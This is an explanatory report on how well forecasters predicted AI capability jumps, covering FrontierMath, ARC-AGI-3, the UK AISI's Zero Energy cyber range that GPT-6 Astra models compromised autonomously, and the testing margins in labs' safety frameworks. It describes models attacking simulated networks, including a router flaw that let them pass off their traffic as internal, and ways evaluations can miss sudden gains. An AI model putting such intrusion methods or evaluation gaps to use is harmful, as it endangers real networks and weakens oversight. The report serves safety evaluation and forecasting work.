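The real score was 94%. The forecast was more accurate when o3's sudden gain was counted as part of the trend than when it was counted as a one-off. Nobody could have known in advance which interpretation was right, and two data points are far too few to choose between them. The calculation was also made in hindsight, but it shows that a forecast of the next jump can depend mostly on how the forecaster interprets the last one.

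Predicting a benchmark score is also different from predicting what a model with that score can do. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected slower growth in FrontierMath scores and a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

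### Two benchmarks that started near zero

Scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose even more steeply than scores on the whole benchmark. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025. In September 2026, the news outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

The forecasts by Todd and the AI Digest respondents were for FrontierMath as a whole, so neither directly predicted Tier 4 scores. But scores on the full benchmark had been climbing since o3, and 5% on Tier 4 is well above what guessing would achieve on problems with free-form answers. Models were already succeeding occasionally, which forecasts of success rates require, but the forecasts lacked an estimate of how quickly the success rate would grow.

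Forecasters had much less evidence to use for ARC-AGI-3. The test puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments, where they have to work out for themselves what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

When every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, there is no trend to extrapolate. A forecaster could have argued from other tests that general ability was rising quickly, but couldn't have worked out from the launch scores whether models would reach 70% in eight months or eight years. The same problem arises with smaller models when an ability appears only after loss falls below a threshold.

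### A simulated network that fell early

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. It spent five months building the hardest one, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that both models had done so. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure fault cut its twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

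The forecast was wrong, but AISI had made it for a slightly different test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a mistake in the router settings that let the models pass off their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and no security team was watching. From the intended starting point, the models might have needed more time or failed more often.

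AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of hacking task that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The length would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

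The February estimate had seemed robust because the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. The curve therefore didn't depend on one unusual data point, but the next model could still depart from it. AISI says that the fitted trend is not a prediction.

The test suite also ran out of hard tasks as progress sped up. Its longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process, so the suite could no longer measure how far ahead of the trend the model was.

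Measuring partial progress can help forecasters, as results on an easier range, The Last Ones, show. An attack on this network has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, so a count of complete attacks would have stayed at zero until then. But AISI also counted steps, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, already averaged 16, or half the attack, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

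In Zero Energy, AISI didn't plant a route through the network, which makes the test more realistic but leaves no fixed sequence of steps to count. The only result that mattered was whether a model recovered an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can reuse. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures therefore don't show whether it came close.

cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* (2026) reports that AISI's forecasts of model progress were too low all year, even though the institute kept raising them.

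### What a gap between releases can hide

None of these gains shows that an ability appeared suddenly during training. Developers save many checkpoints but release few of them, so a gradual improvement over months can reach the public all at once. AISI's tests of two Mythos Preview checkpoints give a small example. The newer checkpoint solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the company had kept both checkpoints internal, outsiders would have seen a single, larger jump at the next release.

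The way a model is tested can matter as much as the model. The choice of scaffold changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified by 29 points. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, 30 points higher than with the standard setup. Post-training also changes between generations, and developers rarely publish enough detail to separate its effect from that of pretraining. Nobody outside the company can calculate a forecast's compute horizon without knowing how much compute was used in training.

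All-or-nothing scoring then exaggerates any remaining difference. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 runs, its failures are compatible with a rate as high as 26%. If the attack has ten stages, a model must pass all of them, and mistakes are independent, then a model that passes each stage 87% of the time succeeds in 26% of runs. A model that passes each stage 97% of the time succeeds in 74%. Under these assumptions, a 10-point rise in reliability at each stage would be enough to produce the observed results, although the true difference may well be larger.

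There is some evidence of a more fundamental change. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, but those contained a planted route, so earlier models had less need to do original research. Only the developer could run the older models' intermediate checkpoints on Zero Energy, which would show when the behaviour began.

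### How safety frameworks deal with the uncertainty

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, concludes that new capabilities of AI models are often hard to predict, even for the companies that develop them. Those companies have safety frameworks that list the capabilities they consider dangerous and the precautions each one requires. From the beginning, these frameworks have relied mainly on repeated testing, and some add a safety margin.

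The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, and at least every three months. It also aimed for a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase, so that a model would trigger a warning well before it became dangerous. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress, again with a margin. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for tests after every doubling. All three companies have since revised these documents.

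A margin avoids the need to predict when an ability will jump, but it still assumes that a model which passes the test won't become dangerous within the next sixfold increase in compute. That assumption is reasonable for an ability that improves steadily, but less safe for one that stays at chance and then rises steeply, unless the warning test measures something that rises earlier, like the step count on The Last Ones. A margin in compute also doesn't protect against improvements from a better scaffold after release.

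The stated purpose of OpenAI's 2023 framework was to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks", as quoted by Epoch AI. The AI Digest survey asked people to predict changes in the risk levels that OpenAI would assign under this framework during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rose, so these forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Three questions can't establish much, but the same people had done far better on benchmark scores.

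The forecasters' largest error, on biological and similar risks, seems to have come from misjudging which part of the risk level's definition would matter. Many argued that models wouldn't help experts invent new kinds of threat, but the level rose because models gave useful help to people with only basic training, which the definition also covered.

Forecasts with known outcomes are still scarce. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, identifies this as one of the field's main weaknesses, because without such forecasts nobody can check how well calibrated a method is. The report recommends that governments prepare for several possible rates of progress and decide in advance which observations would make them change their plans. It also calls for monitoring that can detect a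 break in a trend, since annual assessments may come too late. Engadget reports that after the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.
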